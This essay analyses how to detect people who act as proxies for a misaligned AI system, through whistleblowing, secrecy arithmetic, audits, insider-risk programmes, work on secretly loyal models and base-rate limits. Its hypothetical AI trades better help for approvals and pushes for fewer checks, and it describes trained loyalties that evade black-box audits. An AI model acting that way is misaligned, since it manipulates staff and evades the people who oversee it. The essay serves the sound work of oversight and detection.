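A person who knowingly acts as a proxy for an AI system could reveal what the system asked for and what it offered in return. The best evidence would be saved messages, which the proxy and perhaps the developer would have. Even these could have an innocent explanation, since the system might have been playing a role the person had requested, or the person might have edited the messages to embarrass an employer.

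Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or dangers at work. In 2025, for example, California passed a law to protect some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Some authorities also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

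That model would be hard to copy, because an AI system has no assets of its own to pay a fine with and the freight manager has broken no law. Governments or developers would therefore have to fund the rewards. To persuade a witting proxy to come forward, a reward would have to be worth more than the system's future help, and a proxy who had lied for the system might also want immunity. Large rewards would also attract false claims.

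The number of people who know a secret makes a great difference to how long it lasts. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of *n* witting proxies has a 1% chance of disclosing the arrangement in any year. They decide independently, and a single disclosure exposes everyone. The chance that the secret survives five years is 0.99⁵ⁿ:

- With 10 people, it is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.
- With 100 people, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

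The 1% figure is invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes used three scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years before exposure, then assumed at least a 50% chance of exposure by then. The table applies the resulting estimates to the illustration.

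| Yearly chance that one person discloses | Chance that 10 people keep the secret for five years | Chance that 100 people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest estimate) | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1% (the illustration) | 0.61 | 0.007 |

Using the lowest estimate, Grimes concluded that large conspiracies fail quickly. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had to keep a secret, it would almost certainly come out within four years. But the same estimate implies that 100 people could probably keep a secret for decades.

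The estimates depend heavily on how many people knew. For PRISM, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that the number who knew could have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 30, Grimes's method gives a yearly chance of exposure of about 0.4% per person, a thousand times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators. That was sensible for testing claims about the moon landings, but it makes the estimates a poor guide to how long a small group could keep a secret.

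Robbins also found a mathematical error. When conspirators die or leave, Grimes's model lets the chance that the secret has already come out fall, which is impossible. A reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), points out that the error doesn't affect results for a fixed number of people. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a formula without this error.

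Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, makes more basic objections. Grimes used only conspiracies that someone exposed, which could make secrets look harder to keep than they are. The people who exposed them worked for the institutions involved and found out what others were doing, but were not conspirators themselves, so the cases do not measure how often conspirators confess. A leak also does not expose a conspiracy if nobody believes it. The FBI whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors before the scandal became public. If people believed only one disclosure in five, the illustration's 100 proxies would have a 37% chance of keeping their secret for five years, instead of less than 1%.

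The calculation fails for unwitting proxies, because they have nothing to confess and *n* counts only the people who know. If an AI system had 100 proxies and three of them knew they were proxies, the secret would have an 86% chance of lasting five years. If none of them knew, the formula would put the chance at 100%, no matter how many there were.

An unwitting proxy might still have noticed useful evidence. The freight company could ask its managers whether the adviser's help ever got worse after they refused one of its requests. A manager could answer truthfully without knowing what the answer meant.

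### Complaints from rivals

The freight managers who missed promotions and the AI companies whose products the committee rejected would have reason to complain. But a manager with ordinary forecasts can't know that a colleague's were better. The company could fix this by telling all its managers how accurate each one's forecasts had been.

A rejected AI company would need the purchasing records, including the bids, test results and reasons for the decision, most of which the freight company holds. The innocent explanation is that the rival's product was worse, or that committee members preferred a system they already knew how to use. It would help to run a blind trial in which the members compared forecasts without knowing which system had made them. If they chose the rival's forecasts but still voted to keep the old adviser, they should have to explain why.

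Rival AI companies would also have the skill and money to test the adviser. They would gain from making it look bad, so somebody else would need to repeat their tests.

### Resistance from the people affected

Drivers, warehouse workers and customers might notice the effects of an AI system's influence before anyone understood the cause. Drivers might find that no human could overrule the route planner any more, or office staff might see that colleagues who questioned the adviser kept leaving. Their complaints would be in personnel files, union records and customer-service logs.

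Most of these complaints would have innocent explanations, because people object to job cuts, surveillance and automation even when nobody has a hidden aim. The complaints would be more informative if several unconnected groups described the same pattern, such as disputes that always end with fewer checks on the system.

The complaints would also have to reach the board. If a company let its AI adviser summarize complaints about itself, it would repeat the mistake the British made when they relied on the warrant chiefs to report how unpopular the chiefs were. The board could avoid this by hearing some complaints directly from a union or a regulator.

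### Independent audit

An auditor could combine all these records. The developer's logs would probably be the most valuable, because they contain what the system told each person. They might also show the same pattern at many companies, which no single customer could see. But contracts often limit how long a developer may keep a business customer's logs, and a manager's rise might take years, so the freight company could keep its own copy.

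A suspicious pattern in an audit is often due to chance. Someone who compares two hundred managers in dozens of ways will find some striking differences by luck alone. Auditors could guard against this by writing down what pattern would worry them before they look, then checking any result against new data.

Government agencies already have insider-risk programmes to find staff who might misuse their access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that these programmes should cover AI models too. The US military's AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and some models work on classified networks. Official definitions include insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", but most of the rules assume that an insider is a person. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the conditions where it will work, monitoring it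 continuously, and limiting the harm it could do if both failed.

The paper treats the AI model as the insider and does not discuss people who act for it. An agency could follow the paper's recommendations and still miss a human proxy, especially if one office monitored the models and another vetted the staff. The monitoring office would see a model giving good advice, and the vetting office would see an employee approving reasonable requests. Only someone with both sets of records could notice that the model's advice improved after each approval.

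Investigators can run replay tests on an AI model but not on an employee. Pistillo and colleagues overlook this important advantage when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. Programmes meant to catch human insiders also set a modest standard. Robert Hanssen, one of the paper's examples, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years while working at the FBI.

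### Is loyalty to a person easier to detect?

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that secret loyalties, like the one the CEO has trained into his company's systems in AI Futures Project's story, are easier to defend against than misalignment, for five reasons:

- Defenders might be able to copy the attacker's training method, learn what traces it leaves in a model and look for those traces elsewhere. Banerjee considers this possible but not necessarily likely.
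- The attacker would probably tell an automated AI researcher to do the work. Investigators could look for that instruction in people's messages, which are easier to understand than the output of a very advanced AI system.
- One person is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so models from different companies could check one another.
- Once investigators had traced a loyalty to the person behind it, they could stop that person from trying again.
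- There are few likely suspects. Banerjee suggests about 25 high-priority people, such as senior officials and AI company executives, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes everyone with access to training systems.

Most of these advantages disappear if the AI system isn't acting on anyone's behalf. A misaligned aim can arise in ordinary training, so there may be no attacker's instructions to find and no list of suspects. The same aim could also arise again when the developer trains another model.

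Comparing models from different companies might still work. Banerjee warns that if alignment is very hard, every company's models could be misaligned at once. But a small quirk like the freight adviser's might exist in only one company's model, and forecasts from another company's model would then be a useful check.

Working through people would make a misaligned system somewhat easier to detect, because its proxies have names and jobs and it has to communicate with them in language they understand. However, its messages to an unwitting proxy would mostly be ordinary forecasts and requests, which are far less incriminating than an order to corrupt a model.

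Secret loyalties can also be hard to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train such loyalties into openly available models in ways that escape black-box audits, which examine a model's behaviour but not its internal workings. It also mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

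Banerjee is especially worried about the leaders of AI companies, who could bypass their own monitoring. They might also control the logs that would expose them, which is a good reason for an outside body to keep copies. Banerjee also thinks one company will probably pull ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to check its systems.

### Why a mass search would mostly find innocent people

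Suppose, as a second illustration, that 100 people in a population of a million are proxies. A test correctly flags 90% of proxies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If investigators tested the whole population, they would flag:

- 90 of the 100 proxies
- about 9,999 of the 999,900 other people.

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,000 people they flagged would be proxies, and they would still miss ten others. Even this is optimistic, because nobody has such a test. Researchers would need a group of known proxies to measure its accuracy.

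If a second, equally accurate test made mistakes unrelated to the first's, 81 proxies and about 100 innocent people would fail both. But the mistakes would probably be related, since a successful manager who relied heavily on an AI adviser might fail both tests for the same innocent reason.

Investigators would do better to start with fewer people. Suppose 200 people sat on committees that bought and inspected AI systems, and two of them were proxies. The original test would flag about two proxies and two innocent people, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly.

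Testing the AI system first would narrow the search further. If replays showed that it rewarded compliance, investigators would have a reason to ask who had benefited; otherwise, they would have much less reason to investigate anyone.

### What detection would cost

People tell AI systems about their health, families and legal problems, and searching those conversations for signs of disloyalty would expose all of this. Privacy law has limited even transparency about business. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened company ownership registers to the general public, because public access interfered too much with private life. Some checks need much less information. Auditors would need forecast errors and access decisions to compare the freight adviser's treatment of different managers, but not anyone's conversations.

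A false accusation would be unusually hard to answer. Someone accused of unwittingly serving an AI system can only say that they knew of no such arrangement, and a real unwitting proxy would say the same. Investigators should therefore base their case on what the system and the person did. Often they wouldn't need to punish anyone. The freight company could withdraw the adviser's extra access and hold the committee's vote again without treating the manager as a traitor.

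Governments could also use the charge against their opponents. The law firm Mayer Brown's review, *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), describes how quickly enforcement priorities changed even though Congress had not amended the law. Early in 2025 the US attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Justice Department later dropped foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a member of Congress, for that reason. But in a September memorandum, the president told investigators to pursue FARA charges against non-governmental organizations and people with close foreign ties if they were suspected of supporting "domestic terrorism". Mayer Brown warns that such a broad law is an appealing tool against people whose foreign connections someone considers undesirable.

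A law against serving an AI system could be even easier to abuse, because so many politicians, journalists and campaigners use AI. Some argue openly for AI rights, which a hostile government could present as evidence of disloyalty. A safer law would require proof that the system had given someone better help in return for something. It would also let the accused examine that proof, and an independent court would decide the case. An innocent manager under suspicion could ask for a replay test to show that the AI adviser had treated everyone alike.
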